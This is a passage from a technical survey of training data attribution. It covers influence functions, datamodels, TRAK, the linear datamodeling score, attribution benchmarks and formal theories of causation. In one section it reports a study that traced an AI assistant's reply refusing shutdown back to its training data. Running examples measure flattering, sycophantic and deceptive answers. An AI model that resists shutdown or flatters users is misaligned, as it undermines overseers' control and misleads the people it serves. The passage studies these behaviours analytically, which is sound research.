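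The cloud gives more weight to parameter settings that have a low training loss and are close to the finished model. The researchers sample from it by running a modified form of training that adds random noise at every step and pulls the parameters back towards their starting point. They record the loss on z and the measurement as the parameters change. No step requires an inverse, so the definition still works when the loss has flat directions.

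Probability theory links this negative covariance to the classical formula. Changing the weight on z's loss changes how likely each setting is in the cloud, and the average measurement changes at a rate exactly equal to the negative covariance. If the Hessian is invertible, the leading term of this rate is the ordinary influence function. When the pull towards the finished model is included, the leading term is the damped influence function. The remaining terms account for some of the curvature that the classical formula ignores.

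The covariance estimates an average effect over models near the finished one, not over new training runs. The user chooses how tightly the cloud is concentrated around that model, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that this choice partly defines what the method measures. They have no rigorous rule for making it. The method also fails on the two-parameter model because the cloud is symmetrical around (1, 1). For every nearby model with a higher prediction, there is another with a prediction lower by the same amount and the same loss on the point, so the covariance is zero.

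To test the method, they retrained image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the actual losses with the method's predictions. The method did about as well as the best approximation to the classical formula, slightly better with small datasets and slightly worse with large ones. It did worse than that approximation when they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling nearby language models. In their conference presentation, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) listed a model size of about 3 billion parameters among the method's limitations.

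### Influence functions for large language models

Researchers could apply classical influence functions to much larger models once they found an approximation to the inverse Hessian that takes little compute. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously analysed this way had 300 million.

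A full Hessian for 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Older methods avoid writing it out by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, but they can need thousands of repetitions, each at least as expensive as computing a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC:

1. Treat the layers of the network as independent, which splits the Gauss-Newton matrix into one block for each layer.
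2. Approximate each block by combining two much smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs do. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with about two million.
3. Use measured gradients to correct the amount of curvature in each direction, then add the damping.
4. Multiply the approximate inverse by the gradient of the measurement once, then compare the result with the gradient of every candidate training sequence.

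The last step makes large searches possible because the slow multiplication happens once per measurement rather than once per training sequence. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method and far faster. However, Grosse and colleagues judged accuracy by how well the estimates matched the proximal Bregman response function, and did not test how well that function matches retraining.

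Grosse and colleagues measured, among other things, the probability of a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring training sequences shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a passage in which the computer Hal seems lonely and asks why its crew must leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The researchers saw a similar shift towards more abstract connections in programming, mathematics and text in other languages. They concluded that role-playing like the shutdown reply came from imitating descriptions in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning.

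The shutdown reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the researchers calculated the influences for a pre-trained model. The scores therefore concern which pre-training sequences would make the pre-trained model more likely to produce that text, and leave out the effects of fine-tuning. The researchers searched only part of the pre-training data and considered only some of each model's layers, so they may have missed more influential sequences. They also expected the method to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a new internal mechanism. The scores make imitation a plausible explanation of the reply, but they can't rule out a contribution from a process the method doesn't capture.

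Training sequences had a substantial influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero. This effect of order is hard to explain by similarity of topic. Influence was also spread across many sequences, although a small number scored far above the rest.

### Whether the estimates are fragile

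Basu, Pope and Feizi had already challenged the use of influence functions in deep networks in 2020. Bae and colleagues report that Basu's team compared the estimates with leave-one-out retraining and found that accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of the weight penalty, the method of approximating the inverse and the test example. Basu's team concluded that the estimates were often "fragile" and "erroneous".

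Bae and colleagues reply that the estimates accurately answer a different question. Using networks that classify handwritten digits, they compared the changes in loss that the formula predicted with the changes that three procedures produced. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response function |
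|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

If each correlation was calculated from 20 removals, as in the rest of the study, unrelated rankings would give values with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The correlations for retraining from the original start are therefore consistent with no relationship, while most of those in the last column are far too high to be chance. These high correlations are good evidence that the formula approximates the local adjustment, at least in small networks.

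The table is weaker evidence that the formula is unrelated to retraining, because with one retrained model for each removed example, training noise could hide a real relationship. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply to the fragility findings in this way.

If noise is the whole problem, averaging over enough seeds should bring the estimates into line with retraining, but if the formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining, some disagreement should remain however many seeds are used. Averaging did bring predictions and retraining into line in the concrete-strength experiment, but that experiment used a small network on which unrolled differentiation and the influence formula nearly agree. In the *LoRIF* experiment with GPT-2, a large gap remained after averaging over 50 seeds. Some of that gap may still be noise, so it remains open whether noise is the whole problem for language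 models.

### What a high score allows one to say

Suppose a developer measures how likely a model is to give a particular flattering answer, and one document receives the highest influence score. The best-supported reading is that giving this document slightly more weight would make the answer more likely, provided that the model's other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their current values. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of fine-tuning data, also interprets its scores locally, taking a positive score to predict that a small increase in an example's weight raises the measurement and a small decrease lowers it.

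The score does not show that the model would have been candid without the document. That claim is about retraining, and the warm-start gap alone can make the score completely different from the effect of retraining. The highest score also does not make the document the main cause, since many others may each contribute only a little less, and a different amount of damping could rank another document first.

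A high-scoring document need not contain any flattery either. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with a simpler kind of property, grammatical patterns. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained matching models without the sentences that contained a chosen pattern. Comparing the models let them check that the pattern had been learned from those sentences before they tested whether influence functions would find them. For the pattern in "The boy hurt himself", they looked for training sentences with more influence on that sentence than on "The boy hurt herself". High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern. The proportion that did varied with the pattern, the size of the model and the approximation.

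Some sentences that do not contain a grammatical pattern may still have helped to teach it to the model. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study of 15 such patterns by Dai and others. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain a pattern lowered the model's accuracy on it more than removing the same number of random sentences. A developer who ignores high-scoring documents because they look irrelevant could therefore discard real evidence.

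In searches for facts, the opposite risk is missing plainly relevant documents. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents stating the fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases. Those documents may not all have mattered to the answer, since the model could have learned the fact elsewhere. But a developer can't assume that the top of the ranking contains every relevant source.

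A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. The point in the two-parameter model scored zero because the model had learned it perfectly, even though it was the only reason the prediction was 1. A language model's loss on a passage never reaches exactly zero, but the gradient can be tiny once the model has learned the passage thoroughly. A developer who used low scores to rule out documents could therefore rule out some that taught the behaviour.

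## Datamodels and how their predictions are checked

Influence functions can miss a document that the finished model has learned thoroughly. A datamodel avoids this by using models trained without the document. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) tried the approach on image classifiers small enough to train hundreds of thousands of times.

### Fitting a datamodel

Most of their experiments used the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. The measurement was a margin, the amount by which a classifier preferred the correct label for one test picture to the best wrong label. Fitting a datamodel for that test picture takes four steps:

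1. Draw a random half of the training pictures.
2. Train a new classifier on that half, with new random choices, and record its margin on the test picture.
3. Repeat with many other random halves, keeping some of the results back for tuning and testing.
4. Fit a function that predicts the margin from the list of training pictures in each half.

If S is the set of pictures in a half, the prediction is

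β₀ + the sum of βᵢ over every picture i in S

The function uses only which pictures were present, not what they show. Its coefficients minimise the average squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute sizes. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, on the assumption that most training pictures hardly matter to any one test picture. A datamodel fitted without the penalty to 300,000 classifiers predicted less accurately than one fitted with it to 10,000.

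To test the fit, Ilyas and colleagues drew new halves of the training set, trained 100 classifiers on each and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. Training a network takes hundreds of steps on a loss with no simple shape, and they say they have little justification for why a plain sum should predict the result so well.

Each classifier yields a margin on every test picture, so the same classifiers can be used for all of them. Even so, the researchers trained 300,000 classifiers on half-size subsets, and 3.15 million across the four subset sizes they tried on CIFAR-10. Each half-size run took 17 seconds on one GPU, so a machine with eight GPUs could train about 40,000 classifiers a day. If each run took an hour on one GPU, as fine-tuning a small language model might, 300,000 runs would take the same machine more than four years.

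### What a coefficient measures

The leave-one-out effect starts from the full data and removes one example. A datamodel coefficient instead compares models trained on random halves of the data that include the example with models trained on halves that do not. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, with half-size subsets, no penalty and enough models, each coefficient is proportional to the difference between the two groups' averages. The coefficient therefore averages over seeds and over which other examples were in the training set.

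Averaging over which other documents are present can greatly change a document's measured effect. Suppose one document gives the city where a laboratory is and another gives the country that the city is in. A model trained on both names the laboratory's country 80% of the time, and otherwise it never does. Removing the first document from the full data lowers this rate by 80 points. In random halves of the data, the second document is missing about half the time, and then the first makes no difference, so its coefficient is only about 40. The fitted function predicts 60% with both documents, 20% with one and −20% with neither.

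The coefficient of 40 is correct as an average over random halves of the data, but a developer who used it to predict the effect of deleting one document from the full data would be wrong by a factor of two. Coefficients also change with the size of the subsets. Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes the whole range of models a training procedure can produce, rather than one particular model.

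### How TRAK avoids most of the retraining

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, replaced most of the training runs with a calculation on a much smaller number of trained models. TRAK works as follows for a classifier:

1. Treat the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression in which each example's gradient serves as its input.
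2. Multiply every gradient by a random matrix. This reduces it from millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand, while roughly preserving how closely any two gradients align.
3. Score the training examples with a standard formula for how a logistic regression changes when one example is removed.
4. Average the results over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

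The formula in the third step is

φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

where φ is the compressed gradient for the test example and each row of Φ is the compressed gradient for a training example. Q contains, for each training example, one minus the probability that the model gives its correct label. The matrix ΦᵀΦ stands in for the Hessian. Park and colleagues point out that an influence function with the Gauss-Newton approximation leads to the same formula, so TRAK is closer to an influence function averaged over several models than to a cheap way of fitting a datamodel's regression.

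Training each model on a subset helps with examples that a model has learned too well. TRAK uses each model to score all the training examples, including those the model wasn't trained on. A model usually predicts those less confidently, so their entries in Q are larger. An example can therefore get a substantial score even if every model trained on it predicts it perfectly.

Across several image and language tasks, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels did, using on average less than a hundredth of the computation. Some of the models TRAK uses can come from the same training run. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored 0.329 on Park and colleagues' test of predictions with 100 saved copies from five training runs, and 0.355 with 100 copies from separate runs.

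However, the two methods' scores for individual training examples were only weakly correlated. Among training pictures with nonzero datamodel coefficients, the rank correlation between those coefficients and TRAK's scores averaged 0.26. For earlier influence methods, it was 0.03 or less.

### The linear datamodeling score

Those figures come from the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced in the same work and is now the standard measure of attribution methods. They drew 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each half and averaged the five measurements. For each half, they also added up the attribution method's scores for the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the averaged measurements. They calculated it for each of 2,000 test examples and averaged the results.

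A small invented case shows the calculation for one measurement, the share of flattering answers.

| Random half | Sum of attribution scores | Average flattery after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 34% |
| B | 0.5 | 31% |
| C | 0.2 | 32% |
| D | −0.4 | 27% |

The attribution scores rank B above C, but retraining gives the opposite order. The other two are ranked correctly, so the rank correlation is 0.8.

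Multiplying every attribution score by ten would leave the result at 0.8, because only the ranking counts. A method can score well while getting the size of every effect wrong. When Ilyas and Engstrom compared predicted with actual losses, the predictions from TRAK and influence functions had the wrong order of magnitude. They had to rescale these predictions to show them on the same plot, but did not have to rescale MAGIC's.

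The score also tests groups of examples, not individual ones. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) calls the predicted quantity "expected leave-some-out" retraining. The score assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case in which this assumption makes the score undefined. Four out of six subsets produce the outcome of interest, but the attribution scores add up to the same total for all six, so the subsets can't be ranked. This would happen if a behaviour needed one document from each of two pairs and every subset contained two of the four documents. All four documents would be equally important, so every subset would have the same total, but the two subsets made up of a single pair would not produce the behaviour. A datamodel that allows for interactions can predict all six outcomes correctly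 and still have no linear datamodeling score.

### How training noise lowers the score

Five models per half are too few to remove the randomness of training, so even a perfect method scores below 1. Vary and colleagues give the size of the reduction:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of seeds per subset. The noise-to-signal ratio, λ, is the variance between seeds on the same subset divided by the variance between the subsets' true averages. It is unrelated to the damping constant, which is also written λ. The true correlation is the one we would observe with unlimited seeds.

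The formula follows from the definition of a correlation as the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. Noise from retraining is unrelated to the attribution scores, so on average it does not change the covariance. But it increases the variance of the retrained results by λ/R times the true variance, which enlarges the denominator.

The table applies the formula to the three ratios that Vary and colleagues measured.

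| Task | λ | True correlation left with one seed | With five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 classifying CIFAR-10 pictures | 3.43 | 48% | 77% |
| BERT judging whether a sentence answers a question | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-2 predicting Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |

On CIFAR-10, a method that predicted every average perfectly would still score only 0.48 when checked against one retrained model per subset. If the same ratio held in Park and colleagues' experiment, TRAK's 0.355 with five seeds would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.46. The formula is for ordinary correlations, while the linear datamodeling score uses rank correlations, but the two differed by at most about 0.02 in Vary and colleagues' tests.

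Because the reduction does not depend on the attribution method, it should rarely change which of two methods does better on the same task. Comparing scores between tasks is riskier because the reduction differs by task. For example, a method that scores 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on GPT-2, with five seeds for each, has a true correlation of 0.52 in both cases. The language models' low ratios may be partly due to BERT and GPT-2 each starting from a fixed pre-trained model, whereas the image classifiers started from random parameters.

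The ratio also depends on how much data the test removes. If effects add up, the variance in results across random removals of 1% of the data is about 25 times smaller than across random removals of half. With the same variance between seeds, λ for CIFAR-10 would rise to about 87, and a test using one seed would show only 11% of the true correlation. Removing half the data makes the signal much easier to detect, but few developers would ever delete that much.

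Vary and colleagues also show how to correct for the noise. They estimate the noise variance from the spread between models trained on the same subset, which takes only two seeds per subset, and subtract it before calculating the correlation. This method reproduced the usual five-seed score with the same accuracy using between a fifth and a half as many training runs. A second correction removes a bias in rank correlations calculated from few subsets. Corrected estimates from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96.

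To check these corrections on CIFAR-10 alone, the researchers needed 12,000 classifiers, with 40 seeds for each of 300 subsets. The corrections improve the estimate of an attribution method's accuracy but do not change its attributions.

### From random subsets to chosen ones

A high linear datamodeling score is good evidence that a method can predict what happens when a developer trains on a random part of the data. Developers usually want to know what happens when they delete the few documents that seem to have caused a behaviour, and a method with a high score can still predict that badly.

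Chen and colleagues show that, when the effects of training examples are additive, the score for random subsets is roughly the correlation between the examples' estimated and true influences. Suppose 50,000 documents affect a sycophancy score. Ten of them each raise it by 0.2 percentage points, and the rest have effects of around 0.02 points, some positive and some negative. An attribution method estimates every small effect correctly but assigns the ten documents zero influence. Its estimates still have a 0.99 correlation with the true influences. Removing the ten documents would lower the sycophancy score by 2 points, but the method predicts no change.

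The small effects dominate because there are so many of them, and because a random half contains about five of the ten important documents. This problem is most likely to affect rare behaviours, since a handful of examples may be responsible for them. There may also be no differences between subsets to rank. If a deceptive answer appears in one response out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts will usually record zero for each subset.

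Some methods can also predict the effects of deliberate removals. For each test image, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images and retrained the model. They chose which images to remove in five ways: by highest datamodel coefficient, by lowest datamodel coefficient, and by three rules based on simpler measures of relevance. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a collection of satellite images.

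This is strong evidence, because the researchers fitted the datamodels only to random subsets. But the case is favourable, because they used hundreds of thousands of training runs and the removals ranged from trivial to drastic, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Ilyas and colleagues do not expect a linear datamodel to be right about every possible subset.

They also used datamodels to search for the smallest set of training pictures whose removal would make a classifier misclassify a test picture. For a fifth of the test pictures, they estimated that removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training pictures would be enough. In more than 90% of the 300 cases they examined, retraining without the estimated set produced the mistake. TRAK with 100 models was about as good at finding such sets as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models.

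Finding a set of training examples that works is easier than finding the most influential one. Picking the examples with the highest individual scores assumes that the most influential set of ten contains the most influential set of nine. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) introduces an algorithm that finds the most influential set exactly for certain regression problems, and reports that this assumption often fails. A developer who picks examples in order of their scores can therefore miss a group with more influence than the top-ranked examples.

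Researchers have responded by adding a second test, in which they delete the highest-ranked examples and retrain. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) counts how many test examples the retrained classifier gets wrong, averaged over three seeds. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) removes the 1,000 training pictures that seem to have contributed most to a generated image, and compares the result with removing 1,000 at random. The two kinds of test can agree. In *LoRIF*, the method with the higher linear datamodeling score also ranked single removals slightly better, after averaging over 50 seeds.

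### Practical tests for language models

The linear datamodeling score usually takes hundreds of training runs, even in its standard form, which rules it out for large language models. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that instead measures how useful attribution scores are for three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding unsafe examples and finding the source of a fact. It compares attribution methods with simpler tools such as keyword search.

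For pre-training, each method selected text to continue training a one-billion-parameter model, and the researchers averaged the model's accuracy on seven tests. Starting from the later of two checkpoints, randomly chosen text gave 49.8%. Keyword search and a method that compares gradients both gave 50.3%, but comparing gradients took 11 times as much computation. A classifier that selects educational text without using attribution gave the best result, 50.6%.

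Attribution did no better than random selection at choosing fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter model. Two gradient methods, one of them LESS, scored below the average of three random selections on all three tests. Some of the gaps were small enough to be noise, since the random selections differed from one another by up to 1.5 points.

**Finding unsafe examples.** Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and ranked all the examples with each method. In a harder version, the harmless data included replies that refused dangerous requests. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on a scale where 1 means that every unsafe example ranked above every harmless one. The last column covers the third job and gives the share of relevant training examples that appeared in the top 50.

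| Method | Unsafe examples | With refusals added | Sources of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Wildguard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | not tested |
| Keyword search | not tested | not tested | 0.313 |

Adding refusals hardly affected the safety classifier but badly hurt every method that compares examples by similarity. A refusal shares its subject and much of its wording with the unsafe answer to the same request, and the methods often failed to distinguish the two. A developer tracing sycophancy could have the same problem, because a candid reply to a user's mistaken opinion looks much like a flattering one.

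An unsafe training example did not necessarily make the model unsafe, so detecting such examples is only indirect evidence about causes. Jiao and colleagues therefore also retrained models without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, and the resulting models were safer.

**Finding the source of a fact.** Earlier benchmarks favoured keyword search because passages supporting a fact usually shared words with the question. Jiao and colleagues broke this link by replacing names in the training data, for example changing Microsoft to Google. With a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, LESS then placed 50% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 38% for similarity of representations and 31% for keyword search. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best attribution method matched similarity of representations. The researchers did not test influence functions with EK-FAC on the Llama model because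 they could not scale the method to that size.

No method performed best on all three tasks. Methods that compare only the directions of gradients generally did better than those that also use their lengths, possibly because using length can let a few examples with very long gradients take most of the top places in a ranking.

Finding texts that state a fact is also different from finding the texts that taught it to a model, as Park and colleagues showed with a small language model fine-tuned on short factual texts. Keyword search was much better than TRAK at retrieving texts that stated a given fact. But when the researchers removed the texts that each method ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy on those facts fell by 34% for TRAK and 10% for keyword search. Removing the texts that the dataset labelled as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 12%.

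Park and colleagues suggest that the model may have combined facts from several texts, or learned from their form. For example, a text saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help a model infer that a person from Korea is Korean. Keyword search would have scored higher than TRAK on a benchmark that measures only the retrieval of stated facts, even though the texts TRAK found mattered more to what the model learned.

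## Redundant examples and joint causes

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains a thousand near-identical examples in which an assistant praises a user's mistaken opinion. The developer fixes every random choice in training, so each version of the data produces exactly one model. The model trained on everything endorses 31% of mistaken opinions. It would still endorse 31% if trained with at least 100 of these examples, but only 12% with fewer. Removing any single example therefore does not change the rate, but removing all thousand lowers it by 19 percentage points.

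Each leave-one-out question here is well posed, but we can't infer that the examples together made no difference just because no single one did. Averaging over more seeds would not help, because the true leave-one-out effect of each of the thousand examples is zero.

### Causes that make no difference

The leave-one-out effect applies the legal but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. The test has two well-known kinds of counterexample.

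Lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match in it. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so the fire is **overdetermined** and neither cause passes the but-for test.

**Pre-emption.** Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle.

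The flattering examples are a case of overdetermination, since any 100 of them are enough. Pre-emption can arise from the order of the data. For example, a model could have one weight w that starts at 0, a learning rate of 1, and two training examples that each have the loss ½(w − 1)². The first example moves w to 1, so the second has a gradient of zero. Without the first example, the second would have moved w to 1 instead. Both therefore have a leave-one-out effect of zero, although only the first changed w.

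Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, propose a definition of "actual cause" that handles both kinds of case. They describe a situation by a set of variables and equations, and count one event as a cause of another if three conditions hold:

1. Both events happened.
2. There is some contingency, meaning a change to other variables, under which the effect depends on the candidate cause. The contingency must not interfere with the process that actually produced the effect. With the candidate in place, the effect must still occur if only part of the change is made, or if intermediate steps keep their actual values.
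3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire if dropping the match is.

The lightning qualifies because the fire depends on it if nobody drops a match, and the match qualifies in the same way. Suzy's throw qualifies because the bottle depends on it if Billy doesn't throw. Billy's throw fails the second condition, even though the bottle would depend on it if Suzy didn't throw. His rock never actually hit the bottle, and with that fact held fixed, the bottle survives when Billy throws and Suzy doesn't.

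This verdict depends on having a variable for whose rock hits. If the description records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable and both count as causes. Similarly, in the one-weight model, the earlier example is the only cause if the description includes the update that each example made, but both are causes if it includes only which examples were present and the final value of w. Halpern and Pearl call this dependence "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it turns the dispute into one about which description is better. For a developer, that depends on the purpose. Knowing the updates helps to reconstruct the training run but not to repair the model, because if the example that changed w is deleted, the other one will change it instead.

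Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows only contingencies that hold other variables at their actual values. Imagining away the match is then out of bounds, so the lightning is no longer a cause by itself. The lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. Applied to the flattering examples, this version makes every set of 901 a cause, because removing 901 leaves 99 and removing fewer leaves enough. That is also what a developer would have to delete. (Since the definitions disagree about what counts as a cause, *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination relative to a theory: it occurs when the theory recognises a cause that fails the but-for test.)

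Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add degrees of responsibility. If k other things must change before the effect depends on a candidate cause, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). A voter for the winner of a 6–5 election has responsibility 1, while a voter for the winner of an 11–0 election has 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides first. Each flattering example has responsibility 1/901. When the only relevant changes are deletions, as here, the reciprocal is the number of examples that must be deleted to remove the effect.

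Calculating these verdicts means searching through possible contingencies, whose number grows exponentially. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe exact calculation as intractable beyond toy examples. They average over randomly drawn contingencies instead of searching for one that reveals a dependence. The analyst chooses how to draw them, and the method may miss rare dependences. It also needs a causal model that can simulate each contingency with little compute, whereas for training data each contingency requires another training run.

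### When any two of three groups are enough

A smaller case shows how much sensible measures can differ. Suppose a model shows a behaviour (scored 1) if it was trained on at least two of three groups of data, A, B and C, and otherwise does not (scored 0). Training is deterministic, and the actual model was trained on all three groups.

Adding group A makes a difference only when exactly one of the other two groups is present. A alone is not enough to produce the behaviour, and the other two groups together produce it without A. The effect of adding A is therefore 0 with neither of the other groups present, 1 with one of them and 0 with both. The usual measures all average these three values, but with different weights.

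The leave-one-out effect of A counts only the case where B and C are both present, so it is 0. Training on A alone also gives 0.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, adds the groups one at a time in a random order and credits each with the change when it joins. For a training set of n items, the value of item i is the sum, over every subset S that leaves i out, of

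[|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [m(S with i) − m(S)]

where |S| is the number of items in S and m(S) is the measurement after training on S. Group A makes a difference only when it joins second, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

A linear datamodel is fitted to models trained on random subsets. If each group is in a subset with probability p, independently of the others, A's coefficient is the probability that exactly one of B and C is present, 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.18 when p is 0.9. The coefficient at p = 0.5 is the Banzhaf value. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) explains that the Banzhaf value gives every subset an equal chance of being drawn. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every subset size. Averaging 2p(1 − p) over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1/3 again.

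| Measure | Value for each group | Total for the three |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the group alone | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 1 |
| Datamodel coefficient, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Datamodel coefficient, p = 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.5 | 1.5 |

None of these numbers is a mistaken estimate of another. Which one a developer needs depends on the decision.

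To remove the behaviour, the developer has to delete two groups, and any two will do. Among the scores for single groups, only the degree of responsibility reflects this, because its reciprocal is 2, the number of groups to delete. The leave-one-out effect correctly predicts that deleting A alone will achieve nothing. Deleting one group at a time and remeasuring would work here, because B's effect becomes 1 once A is gone. With the thousand flattering examples, though, the developer would see no change through the first 900 deletions and would probably give up before then.

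**For credit,** such as dividing a payment between data suppliers, Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to the whole effect. Each flattering example gets 0.019 of the 19 points. But the calculation relies on models that nobody would train. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, give the example of a regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records. Ordinary fitting has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records, yet subsets that small carry a tenth of the weight in each Shapley value. For these subsets, an analyst could add a penalty to the loss or treat the subsets as worthless. This choice doesn't affect the model trained on all the data, but it can move credit between records, and Diehl and Wilson show that a biased analyst can exploit this to favour chosen contributors.

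The datamodel is the natural choice for prediction if p resembles the training sets the developer has in mind. The table shows the fitted functions' predictions.

| Groups present | Actual behaviour | Prediction, p = 0.5 | Prediction, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.49 |

The function fitted at 0.9 is approximately right when at most one group is missing, as is the case in 97% of the subsets used to fit it. But it badly mispredicts the effect of deleting two groups, which is the only kind of deletion that would help. Fitting the function to random halves of the data would work no better for the flattering examples. A random half nearly always contains far more than 100 of them, so every coefficient would be practically zero.

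### Images that no single source explains

These cases are invented, but Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, found something similar in image generators. They wanted to know how a generated image would have changed without each source of training data, where a source could be one picture, one artist or all the photographs of one celebrity. Retraining for every source would have taken thousands of runs, so they built generators that could do without some of their parts:

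1. Train a set of models, usually 22, each on a different selection of about half the sources. Average their outputs at every step of generating an image.
2. To remove a source, switch off every model that trained on it. The selections guarantee that each other source still has at least one model left.
3. Generate the image again from the same random noise and measure how far it has moved.

The counterfactual radius of an image is the largest distance between it and the image that would have been generated with any one source removed. If the radius is small, removing any one source would have changed the image little. Across 23 sets of models, the average radius shrank as the training set grew. In a separate experiment with black-and-white handwritten digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images had a radius of exactly zero. Dai and Gifford call such images unattributable, since the same image would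 have been generated whichever single source was removed.

A training image's resemblance to a generated image was a poor guide to its influence. The closest match tended to be influential when the training set was small, but with larger sets, removing a close match often made no visible difference.

To check the method, Dai and Gifford retrained a generator without each of 384 pictures in turn, using the same starting parameters and batches. For 1,024 generated images, they compared the eight most influential training pictures with the eight most similar in appearance. The lists overlapped 283 times with retraining and 272 times with the method, compared with 159 expected by chance. These results support the method's rankings, but they don't test whether an ordinary generator's images would change as little when a source is removed. Switching off half the models also weakens other sources,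 and the models were built to be redundant.

A radius of zero also does not rule out joint causes, because Dai and Gifford removed only one source at a time. In the two-out-of-three case, removing any one group had no effect, even though the behaviour depended entirely on the three groups together. An unattributable image may likewise depend entirely on a few hundred similar pictures.

### Why adding up scores misjudges groups

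The obvious way to score a group is to add up its members' influence scores. In the one-weight model with two examples, the sum is zero and the effect of removing both is −1. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that additivity comes from the approximation behind influence functions. Retraining has no such property. They keep one more term when estimating how removing a group S changes the measurement m:

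(1/N) ∇mᵀ u + (1/2N²) uᵀ K u

Here N is the number of training examples, u is the sum of H⁻¹∇ℓ over the examples in S, and K is the matrix of second derivatives of the measurement. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second term contains a contribution from every pair of examples in S. If the measurement curves upwards, that contribution is positive when both examples push the model in similar directions.

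Suppose the measurement is the loss on a flattering answer, which rises as flattery becomes less likely. For removing one flattering example, let the usual term be 0.01 and the new term 0.0001. For removing a hundred identical examples, the usual term is a hundred times larger and the new term ten thousand times larger, so both equal 1. The sum of scores is then half the estimated effect. If the developer adds a hundred such examples instead, only the usual term changes sign, so the sum overstates their effect.

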